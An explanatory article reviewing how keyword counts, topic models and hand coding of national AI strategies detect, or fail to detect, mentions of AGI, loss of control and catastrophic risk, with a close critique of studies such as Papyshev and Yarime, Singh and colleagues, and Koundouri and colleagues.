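# What text-analysis studies find about catastrophic AI risk in national AI strategies

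## What do these studies analyse, and what do they look for?

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its goals and plans for artificial intelligence, usually without the force of law. Canada published the first one in March 2017, and China and Finland followed later that year. The strategies cover fairly similar topics. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, lists them in *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (2021): spending on research, the use of AI in industries such as transport and health care, skills, the labour market, regulation and standards, and cooperation with other countries.

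Researchers have analysed collections of these documents by counting words, fitting statistical models or sorting passages into categories. Most wanted to know what governments hope to gain from AI or how they mean to regulate it. Few asked directly whether governments write in their official plans about AI that could match human ability, escape human control or kill people on a very large scale, but some of the studies' results bear on that question.

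A strategy binds nobody, whereas a statute such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the existing rules and what conduct it expects. A speech mostly commits only the speaker, so a minister can warn of disaster at a summit while the ministry's five-year plan deals with broadband and training places. Laws on AI are still much rarer than plans. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, found hundreds of AI policies around the world but few legally binding rules. A study of a country's laws and a study of its strategies can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

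*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026), a conference abstract, counts more than 80 countries that released an official AI strategy between 2017 and mid-2025. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) puts the number at over 60. Both figures count countries, and a country can have more than one strategy. Egypt published strategies in 2021 and 2025, and in 2026 its planning minister announced work with the OECD on what may or may not be a third. iAfrica's *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* notes that the announcement came from a different ministry than the one responsible for the current strategy. For the United Kingdom, the OECD's list of *AI initiatives from United Kingdom* includes both a National AI Strategy from 2021 and an AI Opportunities Action Plan from January 2025. It labels the second a "central AI strategy document", but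 anyone looking for a single British strategy still has to choose between them.

### The OECD database and UNESCO's profiles

Radu drew on a database of AI policies that the OECD has kept since 2019, as did Azin and Zandhessami. The OECD relaunched it in July 2025 as the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (Price, 2025, in *Research Tools*) and now calls it the AI Policy Navigator. In March 2025 the old version, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. The OECD's announcement of the new version, *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, gives over 1,300 from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. By 2026 the total was 2,297, according to *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD's documentation for a tool that runs on the database. The contents of a corpus (the set of documents a study analyses)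 taken from the database can therefore differ considerably depending on the month it was downloaded.

The entries counted as "initiatives" also vary widely. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists Canada's national strategy of June 2026 on the same page as a Turkish system for marking exam answers, a transcription tool for civil servants and an ordinance of the municipality of Escobar. The OECD counts only 1,091 documents against those 2,297 initiatives, fewer than one for every two.

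Officials named as contact points by governments and international organisations write the entries in the database, as do the OECD's own analysts. New entries go online at once and are reviewed afterwards, and the contact points validate their data twice a year. The OECD does not assess whether the policies are effective. Because submission is voluntary, a missing entry is weak evidence that a policy does not exist.

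The entry for the Dominican Republic's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA)* (2026) is fairly full. It has the Spanish title, a four-paragraph English summary, the responsible agency, an account of who took part in consultations, and a note that nobody has evaluated the strategy yet. Other entries add a start year, a status, a field for whether the policy is binding, and a link to the official text. The entries vary in quality. Peru's, titled *National AI Strategy*, covers a working draft. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* used an earlier version of the database and had to remove blank records and duplicates, including Argentina's AI plan, which appeared twice.

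For anyone looking for rare and alarming subjects, the gap between the English summary and the full text matters more than any of this. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers wrote that they take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose goals differ from people's. The OECD's entry for the same document, *National AI Strategy* (2025), opens with one sentence about resilience, productivity, growth and innovation, which doesn't mention that risk. In Uruguay's entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), the summary refers only generally to risks to society, human rights and democracy, so a reader who wants to know which risks has to open the Spanish text. For this reason Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*,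 used the OECD database only as a starting point and accepted no summaries as sources.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, keeps country profiles of a different kind, which Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, describes as snapshots of the national AI landscape. UNESCO also helps governments assess how ready they are to apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, using a method it launched in December 2022. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. For India's assessment, UNESCO and its partners consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, companies and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.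 These assessments are useful for finding documents, and for regions where the OECD's coverage is thin. But they describe a country in terms of UNESCO's recommendation, so a word count on them would measure UNESCO's vocabulary at least as much as the government's.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Older policy texts often use the terms "general AI" or "strong AI" instead, and translation adds more variants.

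General-purpose AI has a similar name to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but is a less demanding concept. It means a model or system that can do many different tasks, whether or not it approaches human ability. The EU AI Act uses the term for a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates them and writes a little code can meet that definition without being AGI. "Frontier AI" refers only to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

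Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential even if few people died when it took power.

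Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Schwab and colleagues also include systems that get around human oversight or recursively improve themselves. The term does not specify how much harm results. A trading program that keeps running for an hour after a stop command is out of control, though it may only lose money. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control. In CBRN uplift, an AI system helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it may follow instructions throughout.

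So a researcher who has searched for "existential risk" and found nothing has not yet searched for loss of control, still less for weapons.

### Counting, modelling and coding

A keyword count is the simplest method. The researcher lists words and phrases in what is called a dictionary, and a program counts how often each one occurs in each document. For AGI, the dictionary might include "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "general AI" and "strong AI". The method's main strength is that anyone with the same documents and dictionary can repeat the count. Precision and recall measure how well it works. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant passages that the search flags. If the dictionary flags 10 passages and 8 are about AGI, precision is 80 percent. If the documents contain 16 passages about AGI in all, recall is 50 percent.

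A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without using a dictionary. The researcher feeds in all the documents and, in the common versions, chooses the number of topics beforehand, say twenty. The algorithm typically ignores word order. It might put "university", "talent" and "training" in one group and "privacy", "consent" and "data" in another. It then estimates each group's share of each document, so a strategy might be 30 percent skills and 12 percent data protection. The model produces only word lists and percentages, and the researcher adds labels such as "skills".

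Coding means assigning passages or whole documents to defined categories, and human readers or a language model can do it. The categories might be policy goals. They might be frames, meaning the ways a text can define an issue, for example as an economic opportunity or as a danger. They might also be kinds of provision, a provision being a passage that sets a duty, commitment, prohibition or task. A careful coder can record a confirmed absence as well: a finding that a completed search of a jurisdiction's documents turned up no relevant provision. Where two people code the same text, they usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

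κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Azin and Zandhessami's coders reached an agreement score of 0.78 when they identified the parts of each strategy and 0.72 when they scored the links between those parts. The measure corrects for chance, so two coders who agree on 90 percent of passages, where guessing would give 50 percent, get 0.8.

Even when coders agree well, their results cannot show how often strategies discuss a subject that has no category. Azin and Zandhessami sorted the goals of strategies into twelve types, including economic competitiveness, ethical AI, national security and environmental sustainability. Radu read the strategies of 25 countries under eight headings, including public-sector adoption and workforce skills. Neither scheme has a category for catastrophic risk. A paragraph about losing control of advanced AI would have been coded under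 ethics, security or regulation, if anywhere, and readers could not identify it from the published totals. The schemes are reasonable for their designers' purposes, but they cannot support a claim that governments ignore the danger.

Studies that count keywords report either the share of documents that contain a term or the term's share of all words, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose ten of 50 strategies, each 20,000 words long, mention AGI once. The term then appears in 20 percent of the documents but makes up only 0.001 percent of the words. If instead a single strategy uses it 100 times in a chapter on AGI, it appears in 2 percent of the documents and makes up 0.01 percent of the words. The share of documents is the better measure of how many governments raise the subject, while the share of words is closer to how much they write about it. A very small share of words can therefore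 be compatible with a mention in every fifth document.

### Why the exact corpus matters

Readers also need to know the denominator of any share, which is unclear in Azin and Zandhessami's study. Their abstract and methods describe a sample of "15-20" national strategies from the OECD database. Their table lists 20 countries but 22 titles, because the rows for the United Kingdom and the United States name two documents each. They also collected action plans and budget papers for each country, which the table does not itemise.

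A bigger problem is that nothing in the table is later than September 2021, although Azin and Zandhessami give the period as 2017 to 2025 and write that they took the most recent version of each strategy in January 2025. September 2021 is more than a year before the release of ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to wide public attention, so any conclusion about advanced AI drawn from those 22 titles would be about an earlier period. Azin and Zandhessami also preferred strategies available in English or a major European language, which reduces translation problems but leaves out some governments.

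This does little harm to their own project, which was to map how well goals and policy instruments fit together, but it would seriously distort a count of rare mentions. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2021 British strategy were the only document in the table that mentions AGI. The share would be 5 percent counted by country (1 in 20) and 4.5 percent counted by title (1 in 22). In a sample of 15 countries, it would be 6.7 percent if the United Kingdom were included and zero if it were not.

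## What do topic models of whole strategies find, and can they detect a rare risk?

Many of the large comparisons of national AI strategies use topic models. These studies report that governments write about skills, research, data, regulation and economic growth, in proportions that differ from country to country. The most detailed topic lists contain nothing on human extinction, loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. But a topic model would give much the same result if a few governments did write about these risks, so the lists don't show that none do.

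### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The standard technique is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. Each topic is a list of every word in the corpus with its probability in that topic. In a topic about skills, "training" might have a probability of 3 percent and "tariff" one near zero.

Researchers prepare the text before they run a topic model. In *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, which covers 31 strategies, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) put every word in lower case, reduced it to its base form (so that "risks" becomes "risk") and removed numbers, punctuation and function words such as "a" and "to". They also removed country names, standard abbreviations and very common terms such as "AI" and "strategy". Removing common terms is sensible because a word that appears often in every document can't help to tell documents apart. But "AGI" is also an abbreviation, and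 a list of abbreviations to remove could easily include it.

A program then counts how often each remaining word occurs in each document. Word order is lost, so "loss of control" becomes one "loss" and one "control", and the model can't distinguish these from a financial loss on one page and an export control on another. Researchers can avoid this by joining fixed phrases into single terms beforehand, if they know which phrases they want. *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) states that LDA takes account of a word's context as well as its frequency, but in standard LDA "context" means only the other words in the same document.

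Papyshev and Yarime chose the number of topics by calculating four statistical measures and looking at the results themselves. They settled on three topics because they found larger numbers harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues chose 15 topics for their model of national plans.

The model then estimates two sets of probabilities, which one formula connects:

p(word | document) = Σ p(topic | document) × p(word | topic)

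The sum runs over all topics. Suppose a strategy is 30 percent governance and 70 percent skills. If "risk" has a probability of 2 percent in the governance topic and 0.1 percent in the skills topic, its expected share of the text is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0067, or about 200 occurrences in a strategy of 30,000 words.

Nobody knows either set of probabilities in advance. Singh and colleagues used a version called Gibbs sampling, which starts by assigning each word in each document to a random topic. The program then goes through the corpus many times, reassigning the words one by one. A word is more likely to go to a topic that already has a large share of that document, and to one that already contains many copies of that word. Words that often appear in the same documents gradually end up in the same topic.

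Papyshev and Yarime named their topics by looking at the 20 most frequent words in each, then re-ranking the words to bring out those more specific to it. They called the three topics "Development", "Control" and "Promotion". They had also coded the same strategies by hand and grouped the results under the same three headings, so the labels are not an independent discovery.

### The studies up to 2023

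Van Berkel, Papachristos and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of National Artificial Intelligence Policies*, made one of the first comparisons of this kind, looking for differences between geographical and cultural groups. They searched for policy documents from 25 countries, fitted a topic model, grouped the countries by their results and counted how often the documents referred to eleven ethical principles. Their summary of the findings has no category for catastrophic risk, and such a category would not obviously fit in a count of ethical principles.

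Papyshev and Yarime combined the topic model with hand coding. They found 41 strategies in three databases and dropped seven because they could find no English text and three because they covered more than AI, which left 31, published between 2017 and 2021. Their hand coding produced thirteen functions that governments take on, none of which is preventing catastrophe. Only human capital (education, training and recruiting talent) occurs in every strategy. Ethics, research and regulation each occur in 24, and national security in eight. They give several of these counts out of 34, which doesn't match a corpus of 31.

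In the topic model, Control makes up 39 percent of the corpus, Development 32 percent and Promotion 28 percent. "Control" here means what the state does about AI through ethics codes, regulation and rules on data, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how much the strategies discuss loss of control, such as people being unable to switch off an AI system.

Papyshev and Yarime averaged the results of the two methods to make the final classification. Lithuania's strategy scores 40 percent for Promotion in the hand coding and 35 percent in the topic model, so its average is 37.5 percent and it falls in the Promotion group. Averaging can change a country's group. New Zealand's strategy is more than 70 percent Control in the topic model, but the country is also classified under Promotion.

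Papyshev and Yarime's corpus contains a test case, the British strategy of 2021, which mentions non-aligned AGI. They found eleven of the thirteen functions in that strategy, more than in any other, and classified the United Kingdom under Promotion. Both results may well be right, but a reader could not learn from the thirteen functions or the three topics that the strategy mentions AGI.

Singh and colleagues, at George Mason University in the United States, built a larger corpus that covers 54 countries (counting the EU as one) and includes papers from ministries, agencies and commissions as well as national plans. They report 213 documents in their summary but 221 in their methods section (54 national plans and 167 others). They translated some of the texts with Google Translate and similar tools.

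LDA can produce different topics each time it runs, because it starts from random assignments. Singh and colleagues therefore ran many models and kept the topics the runs had in common, a procedure called ensemble LDA. This makes the results more reliable, but it also makes rare topics harder to detect. If a small cluster of words about catastrophe formed a topic in two runs out of twenty, the procedure would probably discard it as noise.

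The model of national plans has 15 topics, but the published chart shows eight, and the table describes seven of those. The ten leading words in the topic for the United States, China and Japan are "federal", "workforce", "dataset", "domain", "hardware", "benchmark", "engineering", "robot", "cybersecurity" and "technique". Another topic, which links Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius, includes "agriculture", "food" and "entrepreneur". Among the topics for the full set of documents, those closest to danger are one with "bias", "regulator" and "harm", one with "liability", "fault" and "compensation", and two with "attack". These words suggest discrimination, lawsuits and computer security. No leading word in any of the lists refers specifically to catastrophe.

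Some of the leading words, such as "footnote" and "paragraph", look more like drafting habits than policy. Spelling may also affect the topics. "Centre" is a leading word in the German-Swiss, Commonwealth and EU topics, and "programme" is one in two of them. American documents spell both words differently, so spelling alone could group British and European texts together.

In the report's foreword, David Bray of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warns that it is risky to assume AI wants what people want, and calls alignment an unsolved problem for several kinds of neural network. Yet alignment doesn't appear in the topics. The policy documents may hardly mention it, or the model may have been unable to detect it, and we can't tell which from the word lists.

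The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, worked with the consulting firm PwC on a project that used a tool called the National AI Strategy Radar. The tool applied an unsupervised topic model to each paragraph of documents from the OECD's database, and staff at both organisations then agreed on names for the clusters. Yelizarova (2022), in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, says the aim was to give users a surface-level understanding of the documents and help them decide what to read in full. The tool handled only English. Yelizarova reports no cluster for extreme risks and does not claim that the tool could find isolated mentions of them.

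Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, looked more directly at risk by studying how governments play down the risks of AI or talk up its opportunities. They used a structural topic model, which is similar to LDA but lets a topic's share of a document depend on facts such as the document's year or country. They found six common narratives in the policies of 33 countries, and the prominence of these narratives varied over time and between countries. They also identified three roles that governments claim: enabler, leader and regulator.

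*Analysing AI-policy narratives*, a project description by Mettler and Gündüz (who spells his name both ways), lists labour displacement, political unrest and "reinforced totalitarianism" among the challenges that AI poses, but not extinction or loss of control. So even a study of how governments talk about risk can fail to measure catastrophic risk. The three roles don't isolate it either, because a government can act as regulator against a biased hiring program or against a dangerous frontier model.

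Analysing more documents doesn't help detect a rare risk if the results are still reduced to a few broad categories. *Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, by Richet, Dutot and colleagues, analysed 936 policies from 70 countries and regions but summarised government discourse in only three dimensions.

### Newer work

The word "risk" has become more common in discussions of AI policy since the release of ChatGPT, and some newer studies detect this change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Chirita and Chirita, 2026) applies a structural topic model to the national strategies of EU member states. It reports that the strategies put less emphasis on economic opportunity over time and more on governance, compliance and risk management, while the emphasis on developing skills and institutions stays roughly stable.

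Readers worried about catastrophe are more likely to over-interpret this result than any other. Chirita and Chirita group risk management with governance and compliance, and they describe the EU's approach as one that adjusts legal duties to the risk a system poses, so the group could include a passage about paperwork for medical software. Topic shares also add up to 100 percent, so if a government cuts 2,000 words on economic opportunity and leaves its 1,000 words on risk untouched, the share for risk goes up. The finding is also hard to check because the article doesn't include a list of the strategies, the number of topics or a table of shares.

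*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure much more openly. It analyses eight documents from EU bodies, including the AI Act, with a newer method called BERTopic. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, an algorithm groups sentences with similar numbers, and the program then picks out words typical of each group. Sentences such as "Humans must be able to stop the system" and "operators need a shutdown option" can therefore end up in the same group although they share hardly any words.

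Golpayegani and colleagues tested LDA and BERTopic on three texts against a manual analysis and judged BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret. Their eight documents yielded 227 clusters. About 14 percent were too incoherent to name, and the researchers sorted the rest into 100 themes, assigning each cluster to at most three. They found a shift from ethical aspirations before the AI Act to enforcement and compliance after it, while attention to the environment and the future of work declined. *A Comparative Study with LDA and BERTopic* (Söderwall and Telešova, 2025) compares the same two methods on policies from the OECD's database.

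One of the eight documents is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose safety chapter explicitly covers loss of control and CBRN uplift. Golpayegani and colleagues list key themes for it that include "Risk", "Risk assessment", "Risk mitigation" and "Safety and security". These names are reasonable but too general to show which risks the code covers. A catastrophic risk can therefore be lost when themes are named, even if it takes up a substantial part of a text.

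Wang and colleagues (2025) used a structural topic model to compare China, the EU and the United States. Golpayegani and colleagues summarise the result as significant differences in priority areas. Such differences could appear whether all three governments mention catastrophe in passing or none do.

x.Machina, an online platform that maps AI governance, takes another approach: its founders fixed the themes beforehand. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then sorted the countries into four clusters. Their scoring doesn't depend on exact keywords, so two strategies can come out close together although they use different vocabulary.

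The eight themes in this scheme include climate but not safety. A passage on AI systems that escape human control would presumably raise a strategy's scores for ethics or regulation. The fourth cluster, which includes Finland, Jamaica and the United Arab Emirates, contains strategies that cover all eight themes only lightly. A strategy devoted mostly to preventing catastrophe might also be placed in that cluster, and so appear to have little content.

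Antoine and Chalmers are frank about how much depends on the choice of document. For the United States they used the AI Action Plan of 2025. The legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would have put the country elsewhere on their map. The three studies that sort countries into named groups also disagree with one another:

| Country | Papyshev and Yarime | Singh and colleagues | Antoine and Chalmers |
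|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Promotion | Science and technology first movers | Growth-oriented |
| United Kingdom | Promotion | Commonwealth | Growth-oriented |
| India | Promotion | Commonwealth | Balanced (economic and public) |
| China | Development | Science and technology first movers | Balanced (economic and public) |
| Japan | Development | Science and technology first movers | Balanced (economic and public) |

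China and Japan share a group in all three studies. The United States joins them in one and the United Kingdom in the other two. Some of this variation reflects real change, since the documents come from different years, and some must come from the methods. When the broad groupings vary this much, there is little reason to expect the same methods to show whether a strategy contains a single paragraph on a rare risk.

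Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* has the most promising design for finding something that nobody listed in advance. He uses language models, with human checks, to extract frames from strategies in many languages, from 86 countries and the years 2017 to 2026. He defines a frame as a combination of a problem definition, a cause, a moral judgement and a proposed remedy, and measures how each strategy divides its emphasis among its frames. In his preliminary results, most strategies combine several frames, and capacity-building is the most common emphasis. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers.

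He names no catastrophe frame. He derives the frames from the texts, so one could have appeared, and its absence from his summary is somewhat stronger evidence than its absence from a list of eight fixed themes. But the conference abstract reports only the main patterns. A government can also mention a danger without framing it in his sense. For example, a government that says it takes the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously has identified a problem, but not necessarily a cause or a remedy.

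### Three mentions in 30,000 words

Suppose a 30,000-word strategy contains the phrase "existential risk" three times. If each phrase counts as one word, the mentions make up 0.01 percent of the text (3 / 30,000). In a corpus with 49 other strategies of the same length, none of which uses the word "existential", that word appears three times in 1.5 million words.

Researchers may remove the word "existential" before they fit a topic model. They often trim rare words from the vocabulary, because these slow down the calculation and many are typing errors or names. A typical rule drops each word that occurs in fewer than 5 percent of the documents, which for 50 strategies means fewer than three. "Existential" occurs in only one, so this rule would drop it even if that strategy used it 300 times. "Risk" stays, but the three mentions of existential risk are then counted the same way as a reference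 to credit risk.

If the researcher skips this step, the program still has to assign the three uses of "existential" to topics, and they will probably go to one about governance, alongside "risk", "safety" and "regulation". If that topic accounts for 20 percent of the corpus, it holds 300,000 words, and the probability of "existential" within it is 3 / 300,000, or 0.001 percent. A table of the topic's ten or twenty most probable words won't show it, because hundreds of ordinary words rank higher.

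The formula also shows how little the model retains about the strategy itself. If governance makes up 20 percent of that document as well, then

p("existential" | document) = 0.2 × 0.00001 = 0.000002

which comes to 0.06 occurrences in 30,000 words. The real number is three. The model has spread the word thinly over all 50 strategies according to how much each one writes about governance, so even someone with access to the full probabilities couldn't tell which government used it.

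The model is unlikely to give existential risk its own topic. With 15 topics for 1.5 million words, the average topic covers 100,000 words. Even if each of the three mentions sits in a 100-word paragraph on the subject, those paragraphs total only 300 words, or 0.02 percent of the corpus. A separate topic for agriculture would account for far more of the text.

BERTopic captures meaning better but also has trouble with small topics. It usually needs a minimum number of similar passages to form a cluster, ten by default. Three sentences on existential risk would be too few, so the program would treat them as outliers or merge them into a larger cluster on risk.

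Therefore, even if a topic model finds no topic for a risk, the strategies may still mention it. The method has very low recall for detecting mentions, and the same applies to topic models of India's policies or those of the Arab states.

### What the models were built for

Researchers built these models to find out what strategies are mostly about, not to detect three sentences. For that purpose, it is arguably a strength that a stray phrase doesn't change the result. If a government writes 6,000 words on training and 20 on existential risk, the difference gives its ministries some indication of where the money will go, so a method that gave both subjects equal prominence would mislead.

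There is decent evidence that the models work for this purpose. Singh and colleagues checked the four plans in their agriculture topic and found that all four repeatedly stress AI in farming and three have sections dedicated to it. Golpayegani and colleagues tested their clusters against a lawyer's coding of the AI Act and the EU's ethics guidelines before relying on the method for the other documents.

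The absence of a catastrophe topic is some evidence that the strategies don't discuss catastrophe at length, and the evidence is stronger when the model has more topics. If 20 of the 50 strategies each had a 3,000-word chapter on catastrophic risk, those chapters would total 60,000 words, or 4 percent of the corpus, and would have a distinctive vocabulary. A model with 15 topics would have a fair chance of giving them a separate topic. A model with three, like the one Papyshev and Yarime used, would probably include them under Control. The results of Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that long passages on catastrophe were not common in the strategies they collected by 2023. The results can't rule out occasional paragraphs or a full chapter in one country's plan, and they don't cover documents written since.

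In a guided topic model, the researcher supplies seed words that pull related passages towards a chosen theme. Golpayegani and colleagues report that Kajava and colleagues used a guided version of BERTopic in 2025 to track how EU discussions of AI risk changed after the release of ChatGPT. Seeds such as "extinction", "shutdown" and "bioweapon" might make even a small theme visible. But the result then depends on the choice of words, as in a keyword count, and someone still has to read the passages.

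## Is it true that national AI documents do not mention general AI?

This is not true as a general statement. The British government wrote in its 2021 national strategy that it takes the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, and the Indian government's policy think tank defined "general AI" in 2018. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* that none of the official AI documents of eleven countries addresses AGI. They used a term search, which can find a single mention where a topic model cannot, so finding none should be stronger evidence of absence. How much stronger depends on which texts they searched and for which words, and neither is easy to establish.

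### Ten keywords and a separate claim

Koundouri and colleagues examined whether legislation is keeping up with progress towards AGI. They chose Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States because these countries' documents are freely available online. They also included the EU's AI Act and texts from the African Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO. They described each country's approach, compared the countries on matters such as auditing and public participation, and counted uses of ten keywords.

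The keywords are risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. AGI is not among them. ("Ethic" presumably also catches "ethics" and "ethical".) The researchers write in one place that the keywords come from the academic literature, and in another that they are the words that occur most often in the documents. The second account can't be quite right, because "explainable" scores zero in five of the countries.

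They conclude from the counts that the most important words in the documents are "risks", "safety" and "ethics". They report no count to support their statement about AGI, and the methods section doesn't describe a search for the term. Presumably they did search, but a reader can't tell whether they looked for "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or older variants such as "strong AI".

The claim also changes within the paper. According to the abstract, no official AI document of the eleven countries addresses AGI. According to the conclusions, the term AGI doesn't appear in any of the official AI laws that the researchers examined. The second claim is much weaker, because a government can address an issue without using a particular term for it, and most of what governments publish about AI isn't law.

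Koundouri and colleagues suggest two reasons why the documents don't mention AGI. Lawmakers may believe that existing laws are adequate for AGI, or that special laws will become necessary only once somebody has built it. Both explanations assume that lawmakers considered AGI. They may instead have had no reason to mention it, for example in a rule on how a ministry buys software.

The other half of the paper counts 1,639 academic publications on AI and law and 1,015 on AGI. The literature on law has been growing faster, and the researchers take this as grounds for hope that countries and international institutions will cope with AGI. The inference is weak, mainly because growth in articles about legislation doesn't show that legislation is being passed. The researchers also fitted a curve with six coefficients to ten years of data on AI law and one with five coefficients to the data on AGI,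 and curves that flexible will follow almost any ten points closely.

### What the word shares hide

The figures in the keyword table are shares of the word count of each country's text. The paper doesn't give the word counts, but some can be worked out.

In China's row, three keywords score zero and the other seven have only three different values: 0.046, 0.093 and 0.139 percent. These are in a ratio of about 1:2:3, as one, two and three occurrences would produce. If 0.046 percent represents one occurrence, the text has roughly 2,170 words (1 / 0.00046). Allowing for rounding in all three values gives a range of 2,151 to 2,162 words.

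So "risk" occurs once in the Chinese text, "privacy" twice and "safe" three times. The counts could in principle all be twice as high in a text twice as long, but then all seven would have to be even numbers, which would be quite a coincidence. The same method gives lengths for other countries (the numbers in brackets are the implied occurrences):

| Country | Implied length in words | "risk" | "safe" | "privacy" |
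|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,160 | 0.046% (1) | 0.139% (3) | 0.093% (2) |
| Canada | 7,000 | 0.529% (37) | 0.200% (14) | 0.029% (2) |
| United States | 19,600 | 0.516% (101) | 0.301% (59) | 0.194% (38) |
| United Kingdom | 43,000 | 0.742% (about 320) | 0.513% (about 220) | 0.035% (15) |

Measured by shares, China emphasizes privacy more than three times as much as Canada does, although both texts use the word twice. China also scores well above the United Kingdom, whose text uses it about 15 times. One more use of the word in the Chinese regulations would have raised China's score by half.

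The OECD's scores rest on similarly few words. Koundouri and colleagues conclude that the organisation prioritises safety and security, and its 2024 New Delhi declaration has the highest shares in the table for "safe" and "secure". But the declaration is only about 790 words long, so those shares represent six occurrences of "safe" and four of "secure".

The same would apply to AGI if it had a column. A single mention would score 0.046 percent in the Chinese text, the same as "risk", and 0.002 percent in the British one. The scores would differ by about twenty to one even though each government had used the term once.

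The lengths also raise doubts about which texts the researchers counted. For China, the appendix lists four sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI in weather services. The total of 2,160 words seems too short for all four and may cover only the generative AI rules, which are listed first. For the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the shares imply 836 words, which is very short for an international treaty. The link in the appendix leads to a web page about the convention.

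The British figure, by contrast, seems to come from a longer text than the documents listed. "Trustworthiness" scores 0.002 percent, and since the word must occur at least once, the text must have at least 40,000 words. The appendix lists an action plan and a parliamentary bill, which are unlikely to be that long together. Some 320 uses of "risk" would also be surprising in them, since the plan's subtitle promises to boost economic growth by "ramping up AI adoption". Koundouri and colleagues may have added other material, perhaps from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose evaluations they mention elsewhere. It therefore isn't certain which British text contains no mention of AGI.

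### Which documents did they leave out?

If the appendix is accurate, the choice of documents explains much of the result. For the United Kingdom, it lists the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. The latter is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual member of parliament rather than the government. The appendix omits the National AI Strategy of 2021, in which the government describes non-aligned AGI as a risk and mentions "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". The result for the United Kingdom therefore depends on this one omission, at least if the abstract is about official British documents in general.

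For the United States, the appendix lists two memoranda that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025, one on how agencies should use AI and the other on how they should buy it. Memoranda on these subjects have little reason to mention AGI, so we can learn almost nothing from its absence. The administration's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, two months after the paper, so Koundouri and colleagues could not have included it.

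The Chinese documents are the measures on weather services and rules for companies that offer online services. They include neither China's 2017 national strategy nor any document about research. According to the *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition, China has at least two national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does fundamental research and trains talent, with the goal of breakthroughs in core AGI technologies. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence aims to build safe and controllable AGI systems.

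SCSP is interested in which government is better organised to benefit from AGI, so it has a reason to take Chinese ambitions seriously. A research institute's mission also isn't a national strategy. Even so, anyone who concluded from the zero mentions that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI would be badly mistaken.

Some of the entries aren't official documents. For Japan's AI bill, the appendix lists a newspaper article and a post on a legal blog. For the Digital India Act, which India hasn't enacted, it lists a page on a private website. India's list also includes the Information Technology Act of 2000, an unlikely place to find a position on AGI. The appendix lists five documents for Russia, but the keyword table has no row for it, although the claim about AGI covers Russia too. When Koundouri and colleagues list the gaps in each country's regulation, the first gap they give for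 Russia is the lack of a comprehensive AGI law. As far as their paper shows, none of the eleven countries has such a law, but they list this as a gap only for Russia.

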